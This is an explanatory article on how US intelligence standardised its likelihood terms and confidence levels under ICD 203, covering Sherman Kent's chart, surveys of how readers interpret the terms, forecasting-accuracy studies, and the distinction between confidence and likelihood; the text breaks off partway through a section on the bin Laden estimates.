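# ICD 203: the standard probability terms and confidence levels of US intelligence

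## How US intelligence came to standardize its words for uncertainty

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards*, sets the rules that US intelligence agencies follow when they write analysis. One rule requires analysts to describe how likely an event is with a term from a short official list. Each term, such as "likely" or "very unlikely", stands for a range of percentages.

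The intelligence community (IC) is made up of the US government agencies and offices that do intelligence work, such as the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The Director of National Intelligence coordinates them, and the director's office (ODNI) issues ICD 203. The directive covers analytic products, which are finished reports and briefings that give analysts' judgments, rather than raw intelligence such as an intercepted message. The most formal analytic product is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), which gives the whole community's coordinated judgment on one question. The National Intelligence Council (NIC) writes NIEs today, but in the 1950s the CIA's Office of National Estimates and its governing board were responsible for them.

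### Putting a number on a belief

*Assessing Uncertainty in Intelligence* calls such a product estimative intelligence when it makes an uncertain judgment. The judgment carries an estimative probability, which is the analyst's degree of belief that a statement is true, expressed in words or numbers. This differs from the frequency with which a die lands on six, because an analyst can't repeat 1951 many times to count how often an invasion occurs.

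An analyst can still put a number on a degree of belief. Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, and she knows how many are red. She can choose between two bets with the same prize. One pays if country A attacks country B this year, and the other pays if she draws a red ball without looking. With 5 red balls she would probably prefer the bet on the attack, and with 95 she would prefer the bet on the urn. At some number in between, she would have no preference. If that number is 65, her probability of an attack is 65 percent.

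The number describes her and her evidence. A colleague with the same file might stop at 40, and neither would have made an error of arithmetic. The method also has a known weakness: many people dislike bets whose odds they cannot see, so they go over to the urn too early and their number comes out low. (One check is to repeat the exercise with a prize for *no* attack. If the two answers add up to less than 100, that dislike has probably crept in.)

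### "Serious possibility"

In March 1951 the Office of National Estimates issued NIE 29-51, on the chance that the Soviet Union's satellite states would invade Yugoslavia that year. Its key judgment was that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Sherman Kent, a former history professor on the Board of National Estimates, what odds the phrase was meant to convey. Kent said his own figure was about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The chairman was startled, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds.

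In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), Kent recalled that he then put the same question to his colleagues on the board, all of whom had agreed to the wording. Their answers ranged from odds of about 20 to 80 up to 80 to 20. This troubled him more than the misunderstanding with the State Department. The board had been issuing estimates for five months, and its members had perhaps been agreeing on wording without agreeing on what it meant.

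After the episode, Kent and a fellow board member, the lawyer Max Foster, proposed two remedies. The first was to reserve the word "possible" for matters on which an analyst can say only that something is neither certain nor impossible, and to use it without "serious", "distinct" or "barely" in front of it. The second was a chart for matters on which an analyst can give odds. They first tried to assign numbers to eleven phrases, but saw that the evidence could never support such fine distinctions. They then started with the numbers and kept five steps.

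| Kent's phrase | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

The chart's margins leave small gaps, so a 15 percent chance has no phrase. But the chart made readers notice the possibilities that the words left open. Kent's example was an estimate that Castro was "unlikely" to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane before November 1965. As Kent used the word, "unlikely" meant there was still about one chance in four that Castro would try.

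Some colleagues liked the chart enough to pin it to office walls or propose printing it inside the back cover of every NIE. Others laughed, and some objected on principle. Kent disparagingly called those who objected on principle "poets" and counted himself among the "mathematicians". The poets argued that he was using artificial definitions to give ordinary language a precision it does not have, and that a writer sometimes needs a phrase like "may well" to give a rough sense of the odds when the evidence does not support "probably". Kent thought this was fudging. He did concede their point that there are as many poets among readers as among writers, and that a reader who has not learned the chart will miss the meaning however carefully the writer chose the word.

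The effort also met practical obstacles. Writers wanted synonyms, and the accepted list kept growing. "We believe" was added early, apparently through the Director of Central Intelligence himself. No drafter was in a position to tell a director that his revision broke the rules. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and settled for nagging his associates.

### What analysts and officials said the words meant

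Kent said he wrote his article because a colleague, Wark, had consulted him about a survey on the same problem. Wark published the results in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* (1964), which appeared alongside Kent's article in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's in-house journal. He had sent a questionnaire to intelligence analysts at the CIA, DIA and State Department, and received 240 replies. He had also sent a shorter one to policy staffs in the White House, State Department and Pentagon, and received 63. For each of 41 expressions, the analysts marked a probability from 0 to 100 in steps of ten, or "Not Applicable" if they thought no number would fit. Wark counted a consensus where at least 70 percent of answers fell within ten points of the most common one and fewer than 20 percent of respondents had marked "Not Applicable".

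| Expression | Most common answer, analysts | Most common answer, policy officers | Analysts within 10 points | Policy officers within 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90 | 90 | 99% | 94% |
| Probably | 75 | 70 | 90% | 86% |
| Highly likely | 90 | 80 | 80% | 81% |
| Unlikely | 20 | 20 | 80% | 79% |
| Possibly | 50 | 50 | 53% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60 | 70 | 49% | 55% |

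Sixteen of the 41 expressions passed, mostly forms of "probable" and "likely", along with the stronger phrases and some built on "chance". "Serious possibility" failed, and analysts' answers for it clustered around two separate values. Policy officers generally put lower numbers on the words than analysts did, as the chairman had in 1951, though their most common answer for this phrase was the higher one. Kent's story is therefore better evidence that people interpret the words differently than that readers consistently put lower numbers on them than writers do.

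Wark's test was lenient. It allowed ten points either side, so "probably" could mean anything from 60 to 80 percent, and some offices fell outside even that band. His survey was informal, and he suspected that people who disapproved of the whole idea had not replied. Still, only one of the 303 respondents rejected numbers for every expression, which is hard to reconcile with the view that such words have no quantitative meaning.

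### The trial of 1976

Analysts who resisted fixed meanings for probability words, whom Kent called "poets", prevailed for another decade. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014), which draws on declassified files, traces the pressure for change that followed mostly to customers in the Defense Department. Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Ellsworth and his aide Anthony Cordesman complained repeatedly that intelligence reports obscured their limitations and failed to quantify uncertainty. They found allies at DIA. Lt. Gen. Daniel Graham, its director until the end of 1975, had worked under Kent, and during his tenure DIA printed Kent's table inside the cover of its estimates. Lt. Gen. Samuel Wilson, who took over in May 1976, thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, so could his analysts.

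In January 1976 DIA began adding a percentage and a letter to judgments in some of its reports. The percentage gave the probability that the judgment was valid, and the letter gave the analyst's confidence in the source material, from A for high to C for low. This was an early attempt to report separately what ICD 203 now calls likelihood and confidence. DIA asked 750 readers of its short intelligence notices for their opinion. Of the 128 who replied, most favored the percentages and few liked the letters. With so few replies, readers who liked the percentages may well be overrepresented. In July DIA dropped the letters and extended the percentages to all major judgments in the notices.

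The practice lasted at least until August 1977 and probably about two years more in some form. Marchio found no document that explains why it ended, but he thought the departure of its sponsors was among the most important causes. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. There was also little demand outside the Pentagon. A CIA study of April 1977 drew on interviews with 97 producers and consumers of intelligence, none of whom cited the numerical experiments as an example to follow. Some DIA analysts worried that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement. One who had written the notices told Marchio that training had sometimes been poor and that the agency had not consistently tracked how its judgments turned out. The lack of consistent tracking seems the most damaging failing, because without a record of results neither analysts nor readers could learn whether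 judgments the DIA rated at 70 percent proved right about 70 percent of the time.

Some later estimates still used numbers. A 1983 NIE on the Soviet space program defined a five-step scale from "very low" (under 10 percent) to "very high" (over 90 percent), and at least four NIEs between 1992 and 1994 gave percentages or bettor's odds. But these choices were made by individual drafting teams, and another team could define the same words differently or leave them undefined.

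### From the Iraq estimate to the directive

In October 2002 the NIC produced an NIE on Iraq's weapons programs. Its central judgment was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons and no revived nuclear program. The estimate gave confidence levels for its main judgments but did not explain what the levels meant. Better vocabulary would not have corrected the underlying mistake, but it might have made clearer to readers how little evidence supported some of the judgments. In March 2005 the presidential commission that investigated the failure called for "routine analytic practices for quantifying uncertainty."

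The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004 created the post of Director of National Intelligence. According to ODNI's *Objectivity*, the act also required the new office to make someone responsible for the standards of finished intelligence. Reviewers were to check, among other things, whether products "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence in analytic judgments."

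The NIC responded first. From 2005, its estimates included a text box titled "What We Mean When We Say", which arranged likelihood terms from "remote" to "almost certainly" at even intervals along a line. The line had no numbers, and the NIC offered it only as a rough idea of how the terms related. The box also reserved "might" for cases in which analysts could not assess the likelihood, which is close to how Kent had wanted to use "possible". Another paragraph defined high, moderate and low confidence.

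The first ICD 203 followed on June 21, 2007, under Director J. M. McConnell, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues Directives on Analytical Standards, DOCEX*. On uncertainty, it copied the act's wording almost unchanged, including the "or" that conflated uncertainty and confidence. It required analysts to give their level of confidence, explain its basis and note factors such as gaps in the information. It did not list likelihood terms or give percentages. ODNI staff drafted fuller standards for uncertainty in 2007 and 2008, but according to Marchio these were never approved. In 2011 the National Research Council, which advises the government on scientific questions, urged the intelligence community to attach numerical probabilities to its forecasts wherever it could, partly to check its accuracy over time.

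The replacement directive that Director James Clapper signed on January 2, 2015, added the numbers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) ties seven bands of likelihood to percentages, from "almost no chance" at 1 to 5 percent up to "almost certain" at 95 to 99, and treats confidence separately, in line with guidance that ODNI had issued in 2013. Marchio, who wrote while the revision was still in draft, described the scale as an adaptation of Kent's table. It closes the gaps between Kent's percentage ranges and allows two terms for each band, so writers can vary their wording. The larger change is that analysts across the community were now ordered to follow the standard, whereas Kent had relied on persuasion.

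### Whom the directive binds, and what has changed since 2015

The directive applies to every member of the intelligence community, as defined by the National Security Act of 1947, and to any other office designated by the President or jointly by the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the relevant department. It does not cover purely law enforcement information. If a document contains both law enforcement information and intelligence, as an FBI document might, the standards apply only to the intelligence. Agencies may add their own standards to suit their missions.

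All analytic products must meet five standards: they must be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, informed by all available sources, and consistent with nine "tradecraft" standards for how analysis is done. The second of the nine covers uncertainty. The first covers describing the quality and credibility of sources, and the third covers separating evidence from assumption and judgment.

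ODNI has since made at least two technical amendments, and neither changes the likelihood terms. One strengthened the office of the ODNI Analytic Ombuds, the official analysts can go to with complaints about bias or political pressure. The posted copy dates this amendment January 21, 2022, but the amendment cites a memorandum from August 2022, so at least one of those dates must be wrong. The other amendment requires annual training in the standards. The original January 2015 text of ODNI's *Analytic Standards* asked agency heads only to make sure their training programs covered the standards. ICD 203 remains on ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, below a notice that the community's policies are under review for compliance with "Executive direction."

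## The seven likelihood terms and what readers take them to mean

An analyst who states a likelihood in words has to pick the word from one of two parallel rows in ICD 203.

| Range | First row | Second row | Width in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote | 4 |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable | 15 |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable (improbably) | 25 |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 10 |
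| 55–80% | likely | probable (probably) | 25 |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable | 15 |
| 95–99% | almost certain(ly) | nearly certain | 4 |

(The widths are simple subtraction and do not appear in the directive.)

ODNI strongly encourages analysts to use terms from only one row, but they may mix rows if the product includes a disclaimer that the terms indicate the same assessment of probability. Without it, a reader who sees both "likely" and "probable" may assume that the analyst meant two different things. The disclaimer helps less with terms in different bands. ODNI puts "remote" at 1 to 5 percent and "very unlikely" at 5 to 20 percent, but it is not obvious from ordinary usage that "remote" means the lower probability.

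### What follows from the ranges

The bands are symmetric around 50 percent, so an analyst can phrase a judgment either way without changing its meaning. For example, "the government is unlikely to fall" means the same as "the government is likely to survive". The bands vary in width, from four points for "almost certain" to 25 for "likely". This makes some sense, because a move from 1 percent to 5 makes a disaster five times as probable, while a move from 60 to 64 would rarely change anyone's plans.

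Neighboring bands share their endpoints, so an 80 percent chance is both "likely" and "very likely", and ODNI gives no rule for choosing between them. The scale also leaves out 0 and 100 percent, though an analyst who is certain doesn't need a likelihood term. It has no term for a chance of one in a thousand. "Remote" starts at 1 percent, so it would overstate that chance at least tenfold.

The terms covered different ranges in older estimates. Sherman Kent's "almost certain" started at 87 percent, while ODNI's starts at 95. An 85 percent chance was "probable" on Kent's chart and is "highly probable" now.

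### Acting on "likely"

Suppose an official can spend $7 million to protect a site from an attack that would do $10 million of damage. On average, the spending pays off only if the chance of an attack is at least 70 percent. The analyst reports that an attack is "likely". If she means 75 percent, the expected damage is $7.5 million and the official should spend the money, but if she means 60 percent, it is $6 million and he shouldn't. He can't tell which she means without asking her for a number, because 70 percent falls inside the range that "likely" covers. If his threshold were 50 percent, which is below that range, he could decide to spend the money without asking.

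Combining judgments adds to the uncertainty. Suppose a coup will succeed if and only if the army splits and the police stay neutral, and the analyst calls each of these "likely". If the two events are independent, the chance of both is between 0.55 × 0.55 ≈ 0.30 and 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.64, a range that includes parts of the "unlikely" and "likely" bands and all of "roughly even chance". If the two probabilities are equal, each must be at least about 74 percent for the coup to count as "likely", and if each is under about 67 percent, the coup is "unlikely". Real events are rarely independent, and if the analyst doesn't say how these two are connected, the chance of both could be anywhere from 10 to 80 percent.

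### How people translate the terms

Both examples depend on the reader knowing the ranges. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested how well people's interpretations match those ranges, with 924 members of the public, about half of them Australian. Each participant read eight sentences from published US intelligence reports, two for each of the terms "very unlikely", "unlikely", "likely" and "very likely". After each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the number the writer had in mind.

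The researchers randomly assigned people to one of four formats. One group saw the words alone. A second could click a link to open ODNI's table, and a third could hover over a term to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets in the sentence, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The researchers scored each answer by dividing the overlap between the participant's range and the official one by the full span the two ranges covered together. Someone who took "very unlikely" to mean 1 to 15 percent, against the official 5 to 20, shared 10 points of a 19-point span and scored 53 percent. Average overlap was 32 percent for people who saw only the words and 66 percent for people who saw the brackets. The link and the hover box barely helped, with averages of 39 and 40 percent.

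Part of the reason is that people ignored them. Only 47 percent of the link group ever opened the table, and those who did opened it for about two sentences in eight. Even among those who opened it, the overlap was only 44 percent. "Unlikely" caused the most trouble of the four terms. In a separate set of questions that presented the terms without a surrounding sentence, people assigned "almost no chance" a higher probability than ODNI does and "almost certainly" a lower one.

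A reader who takes "likely" to mean 60 to 75 percent has understood the word, but her overlap score is only 60 percent because her range is narrower than the official one. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, therefore re-analyzed the data using the share of the reader's own range that falls inside the official range. By this measure, she scores 100 percent. They also dropped 190 cases in which someone's lowest estimate exceeded their highest, whereas the original team had put such answers in order.

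| Format | Overlap, original score | Overlap, re-analysis | Best estimate inside the band, original analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words alone | 32% | 51% | 59% |
| Link to the table | 39% | 60% | 64% |
| Hover box | 40% | 60% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% | 82% |

Under the new score, agreement rose in every format and was still much higher with brackets than with the others. The new score may be too lenient, since a reader who takes "likely" to mean 78 to 80 percent gets full marks even if the analyst meant 56. But the separate table does poorly whichever score is used. Mandel and Irwin point out that current intelligence practice most resembles the link format, which beat no guidance by only nine points.

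They still hesitate to recommend giving the range in brackets. A reader of "likely (55–80%)" may think that the analyst worked out that range for this particular event, when the range only defines the word. The analyst's own range might be 75 to 85 percent, which straddles two bands.

None of these participants took part as officials who read intelligence every day. Such officials might learn the scale with practice, but Wintle and colleagues cite earlier research that gives some reason for doubt. In it, weather forecasters who had trained to tie particular phrases to particular numbers still varied as much as other people when the context changed.

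### The same word on other scales

An official who did memorize ODNI's ranges would have to set them aside when reading an ally's report. In 2015, Ho, Budescu and colleagues compared the US scale with the one Britain's Defence Intelligence then used and found that the two differed on every phrase (*Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*). NATO and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, each have their own scale.

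| Scale | "Likely" | Next step up |
|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 | 55–80% | very likely, 80–95% |
| NATO (2016) | 60–90% | highly likely, more than 90% |
| UK Defence Intelligence (as of 2015) | 55–70% | very likely, 75–85% |
| IPCC | more than 66% | very likely, more than 90% |

NATO uses five bands. The three below "likely" are "even chance" (40 to 60 percent), "unlikely" (10 to 40) and "highly unlikely" (less than 10). A US analyst would therefore call an 85 percent chance "very likely" and a 57 percent chance "likely", while a NATO analyst would call them "likely" and "even chance".

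Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested the NATO scale on 1,202 adults in the United States and Canada. Everyone first saw the scale, some without its numbers. They then read an analyst's forecast that it was "likely" or "unlikely" that half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, in another version, die). Some people read the word alone, some the word with its numerical range, and some only the range.

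Among the 902 people who had seen the full scale, the share of a reader's range that fell inside NATO's band averaged 40 percent for the word alone, 72 percent for the word with its numeric range, and 75 percent for the numeric range alone. The difference between the last two is within chance, so adding the word to the numeric range made no detectable difference. Including numbers in the scale itself didn't help much either. People who read only the word averaged 40 percent if the scale had numbers and 33 percent if it didn't, and the numbers did not make their best estimates reliably more accurate.

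In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people who read only the word gave a median best estimate of about 50 percent for both "likely" and "unlikely". The design may have exaggerated this result, because the forecast concerned half of the civilians, which could have prompted people to answer 50. In the word-only group, 37 percent answered between 49 and 51. In the experiment by Wintle and colleagues, where people read real sentences, best estimates averaged 73 percent for "likely" and 29 percent for "unlikely". But even after Mandel and Irwin removed the fifty-fifty answers, the word-only group agreed with the scale less than the others did.

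### Fitting the numbers to the words

Another remedy is to keep the words and change the ranges to match how people use them. Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts to rate how well each probability from 0 to 100 percent, in steps of ten, fitted each of eight phrases. The average ratings form a curve for each phrase, and the researchers set the boundary between two phrases where their curves cross. They then tested the scale against the judgments of 27 British analysts, which fell inside the new ranges 79 percent of the time on average, compared with 53 percent for the US ranges.

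The new scale did much better at the two ends, where ODNI's bands are only four points wide. The Canadians' ratings for "remote chance" peaked at 23 percent on average, and their ratings for "very unlikely" at 19. In effect they treated the two as synonyms, and they did the same with "very likely" and "almost certainly". ODNI puts the members of each pair in different bands. (It treats "likely" and "probable" as synonyms, and there the analysts' ratings support it.)

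These samples are small. A scale built this way would also have wider end bands, making it harder for an analyst to tell a reader that a danger has a 2 percent chance of occurring rather than a 10 percent chance.

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) asked 19 language models to put a number from 0 to 100 on each of 11 probability expressions. The models ranked the expressions as people do but generally gave them higher numbers than people had in earlier surveys. "Possible" was the least stable, averaging about 51 against 37 for people. The study also had each model turn numbers into words and, in a separate query, turn the words back into numbers. The best model's final numbers differed from the originals by about 4 points on average, while four small models did worse than if they had answered 50 every time.

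### What seven bands cost

The scale may also lose information before anyone reads the report. If an analyst can tell a 60 percent chance from a 75 percent one, calling both "likely" loses that distinction.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss with 888,328 forecasts. The forecasts came from 1,832 volunteers in a tournament sponsored between 2011 and 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, a US government research agency. The volunteers gave percentages on questions such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

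The researchers graded forecasts with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 60 percent forecast scores 0.16 (0.4 squared) if the event occurs and 0.36 (0.6 squared) if it doesn't. The researchers then replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, because the midpoint is the average of all the numbers in the band, and calculated how much worse the scores became.

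| Forecasters | ICD 203's seven bands | Seven equal bands | Three equal bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.7% worse | 1.9% worse | 11.8% worse |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% |
| Trained groups | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% |
| Superforecasters (top 2 percent) | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% |

Rounding forecasts to ODNI's bands makes most forecasters only slightly less accurate. Superforecasters lost more accuracy, although their percentage losses look large partly because their scores were already close to zero. The comparison with equal bands also supports ODNI's choice of unequal ones. With seven equal bands, the lowest runs from 0 to about 14 percent, so a forecast of 1 percent becomes 7 percent. ODNI's narrow end bands keep that forecast close to 1 percent, but they are also the bands that readers are worst at recognizing.

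About three quarters of the forecasts were multiples of five, as is every boundary between ODNI's bands, so the tie at 80 percent probably comes up fairly often.

Two features of the study limit how well its results apply to intelligence work. The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before a question closed, but many intelligence judgments concern events years away, for which fine distinctions may be less useful. The calculation also assumes that readers convert every term into the midpoint of its band. Since real readers don't do this, the loss in practice is presumably larger than 0.7 percent.

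### Numbers, words or fewer bands

Friedman and colleagues give a case in which a number would have helped. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff agreed that the planned invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had about a 30 percent chance of success, but they wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". He took this to mean that the odds were good. ODNI's term for 30 percent, "unlikely", would have been better than "a fair chance", but not as good as the number.

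Mandel and Irwin would replace the words with either a single percentage or a range. A range could then describe the analyst's own uncertainty about the event, and readers would not confuse it with the definition of a word. The DIA ran a trial in the 1970s, and Wintle and colleagues describe a later one in a Canadian intelligence unit, which put numbers out of ten beside its words from 2004 to 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff resisted at first, but the trial's leader reported that they got used to the practice and that the numbers drew more attention to the analysts' judgments.

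People find probability words more natural to write than numbers, and Mandel and Irwin concede that they can't recommend against words where ease matters more than transparency. In that situation, a fixed list at least steers writers away from the vaguest expressions. Numbers can be ambiguous too, because "70 percent" can mean exactly 70, roughly 70 or at least 70. The less numerate participants in the NATO experiment also agreed less with the official scale, which weakens the argument some defenders make for words, that many readers are bad with numbers.

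Another objection, which Kent's opponents had already raised, is that numbers suggest false precision. The National Intelligence Council said in 2007 that it avoided numbers because they would "imply more rigor than we intend." Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence, asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from greater conviction.

The tournament offers a partial answer, because such differences did carry information and the best forecasters would lose the most accuracy without them. Barbara Mellers, who co-wrote the study, made this point to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, while granting that concerns about false precision can be valid. But the loss was 0.7 percent, small enough that Lowenthal could also cite it to support his view. The better argument for using numbers is that readers misunderstand the words.

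In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst proposes the opposite remedy, which is to use four bands instead of seven. The writer says that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments they wrote or edited used the ICD 203 framework, and that analysts would use a simpler one more often. That may be right, but the writer is wrong to complain that the present scale makes analysts weigh probabilities in 5-point steps, since five of the seven bands are at least ten points wide. Friedman and colleagues did not test four bands, but they found much larger losses with three equal bands than with seven, which suggests that the change would reduce accuracy somewhat.

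One of the four proposed bands is "possible", for chances of 30 to 50 percent. The word seems a poor choice, because Wark's analysts disagreed widely about "possibly" and Kent wanted no odds attached to "possible".

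## High, moderate and low confidence, and how confidence differs from likelihood

A likelihood term gives the chance of an event. In ICD 203, confidence describes the basis for the analyst's judgment, such as whether it came from a dozen good sources or from general knowledge. For major judgments, ODNI asks analysts to explain both the likelihood of the event and their "confidence in the basis for this judgment." That confidence may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgment, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on the analysts' understanding of the topic.

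The directive does not define high, moderate and low confidence. It mentions "high confidence" once, as an example of a confidence level, and never lists the other two. It also does not require analysts to assign a level, so they can describe the basis for a judgment in ordinary prose instead. The directive uses the term loosely, referring first to confidence in the *basis* for a judgment and, two sentences later, to confidence in the judgment itself. These can differ, because an analyst who knows that her evidence is thin may still feel sure of her conclusion.

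### Where the definitions come from

The definitions come from the NIC's text box and from individual agencies. The NIC's version runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the NIC means by it |
|---|---|
| High | The information is of high quality, or the nature of the issue allows a solid judgment, or both. The judgment may still be wrong. |
| Moderate | The information is plausible and credibly sourced, but not good enough or well enough corroborated for high confidence. |
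| Low | The information is questionable or implausible, or too fragmented or poorly corroborated for solid inferences, or the sources raise significant concerns. |

Most agencies adopted the three levels but disagreed about the criteria. According to a National Intelligence University paper, written in 2019 and released by ODNI (2024), they all gave most weight to the quality of the sources. Some also considered the number and nature of the assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. Suppose excellent sources close to a dictator all report that he hasn't decided whether to invade. An agency that considers only sources could have high confidence that the odds of an invasion are roughly even, while one that also considers the difficulty of the question might have only moderate confidence. The paper adds that most products seem to default to "moderate", which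 would make the label nearly useless.

The criteria are also hard to apply. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, note that both the DIA and the NIC count sources, although one decisive source can be enough, just as one credible eyewitness can justify a conviction. It is also unclear how an analyst should combine sources, gaps and the strength of inferences into a single rating. The UK government's *Explaining uncertainty in UK intelligence assessment* (2025) similarly separates a "probability yardstick" from "analytical confidence ratings".

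### Two sentences instead of one

Analysts were confusing likelihood with confidence long before ICD 203. In 1984 an intelligence committee on weapons and space systems produced a "Confidence Level Table" that matched likelihood phrases to ranges of probability. The first ICD 203, in 2007, didn't end the confusion, and over the next several years analysts argued on internal blogs about whether the two ideas differed at all. One analyst thought the intelligence community was using a single scale for ideas that needed at least two.

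Senior readers complained as well. In June 2013 Robert Cardillo, the deputy director of national intelligence for intelligence integration, responded with new guidance. He defined probability as the likelihood that an event will occur, and confidence as the degree of conviction in a judgment, based mainly on trust in the sources. NIC products and material for the President's Daily Brief now had to put the two in separate statements. Other offices could still choose whether to use confidence levels at all. Cardillo promised to extend the separation to the whole community, and the 2015 directive did so by prohibiting products from combining a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

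This invented sentence breaks the rule:

> We have high confidence that the prime minister is likely to resign by June.

A reader may take "high confidence" as a reason to push "likely" up toward certainty. The corrected version separates the two and gives a reason:

> The prime minister is likely to resign by June. We have high confidence in this judgment because three officials with direct access independently report that her party has asked her to resign.

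The rule arguably still allows sentences that leave the likelihood unclear. Saylor Academy's online lesson *Looking at the Fine Print* examines an estimate on Iran that includes a sentence beginning "We judge with high confidence that Iran will not". The sentence arguably complies because it contains no likelihood term, but without one, a reader can't tell whether the analysts put the chance at 85 percent or 99.

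The confusion continued after the 2015 directive. The NIC later asked a contractor to work out what confidence levels represented, and agencies were still issuing new or revised guidance in 2018.

### Can an analyst be almost certain with low confidence?

A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. An analyst who has not studied a two-candidate election might also give each candidate a 50 percent chance, but with low confidence. If she then studied the race rigorously and found it even, her estimate would stay the same but her confidence would rise. Analysts can also be equally confident in different probabilities. The chance of drawing a black card from a shuffled deck is one in two and the chance of drawing an ace is one in thirteen, and both figures warrant the same confidence.

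The coin and the unstudied election differ in second-order uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which probability is right given the available evidence. The analyst is certain that 50 percent is right for the coin, but might consider every probability from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible for the election, which also averages to 50 percent.

Likelihood and confidence are harder to separate near the ends of the probability scale. According to the university paper, an analyst can say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it is nonsensical to say with low confidence that it will "almost certainly" invade. The paper argues that the same factors matter for both measures, so evidence too poor to support more than low confidence is presumably too poor to make anyone almost certain.

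Arithmetic supports this if low confidence means that the analyst thinks the right probability could lie anywhere in a wide range. An analyst whose overall estimate is 97 percent can allow at most a 6 percent chance that the right figure is 50 percent or lower. If she allowed more, her average would fall below 97 percent even if she put all her remaining belief on 100 percent.

In 2007 CIA director Michael Hayden gave President George W. Bush almost exactly the combination that the paper rejects, in a briefing on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. In his memoir, which Friedman and Zeckhauser quote, Hayden recalls saying that the reactor was part of a weapons program: "Of course it is." But the CIA had found no reprocessing plant and no work on a weapon, so he could offer the judgment only "with low confidence". Bush said that his policy of preemption required an imminent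 threat, and decided not to strike. Israel destroyed the reactor later that year.

Hayden used "confidence" to mean direct evidence about this program. His certainty presumably came from background knowledge, such as what a secret reactor is usually for. The university paper counts everything that supports a judgment, including assumptions and method, so strong background knowledge would raise confidence too. In Hayden's sense, it is common to have low confidence in a judgment that is very likely true. A doctor can tell a patient before running any tests that she very probably doesn't have a rare disease, because so few people have it. In Saylor Academy's football example, a casual fan thinks the New England Patriots are "very likely" to win their next game without knowing whom they are playing.

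ICD 203 permits either reading because it lists both source material and understanding of the topic as bases for confidence. On al-Kibar, Friedman and Zeckhauser write that analysts had no reliable evidence that the site was military, but later say the evidence was more reliable than the evidence for Osama bin Laden's hiding place. These statements are consistent only if they refer to different claims, perhaps that Syria was building a reactor and that it was also building a bomb.

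### Four estimates of where bin Laden was

In spring 2011 President Obama's advisers disagreed about the chance that bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The head of the CIA team on the case said 95 percent, and Michael Morell, the agency's deputy director, said 60. Most put it at about 80, and some went as low as 40 or 30. Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

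In *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014) argue that there was a logical way to combine the estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 percent. Suppose one urn has 40 red balls out of 100 and another has 80, and you can't tell which is which. Your chance of drawing a red ball is 60 percent. A lower figure would imply that you were more likely to pick the urn with 40 red balls, which you have no reason to believe. Likewise, the four estimates average 69 percent if they are equally credible. If they aren't, the more credible ones should count for more. Friedman and Zeckhauser would give the lowest estimate less weight because it came from a "red team" whose job was to question the evidence. This would raise the combined estimate further above 50 percent.

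A range also implies a single probability, which is its midpoint unless the analyst has some reason to favor one end. "Between 40 and 80 percent" and "between 20 and 100 percent" both imply 60 percent, so the difference in width does not affect a choice that an official has to make today.

Averaging analysts' estimates assumes that they have all seen the same evidence. Suppose two analysts both start at 5 percent for an attack. One learns of secret arms imports and moves to 30 percent, while the other learns of unannounced air force exercises and moves to 40. The average is 35, but someone who knew both facts should be above 40. If the two clues are independent both when an attack is coming and when it isn't, Bayes' rule gives about 84 percent. In the Abbottabad case, Morell recalled that the advisers were all looking at the same intelligence.

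The width of a range can matter when deciding whether to wait. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore want analysts to express confidence as *responsiveness*, meaning how far new information could move the estimate within a set time. They give three hypothetical cases, each starting with a 70 percent chance that bin Laden is in the compound.

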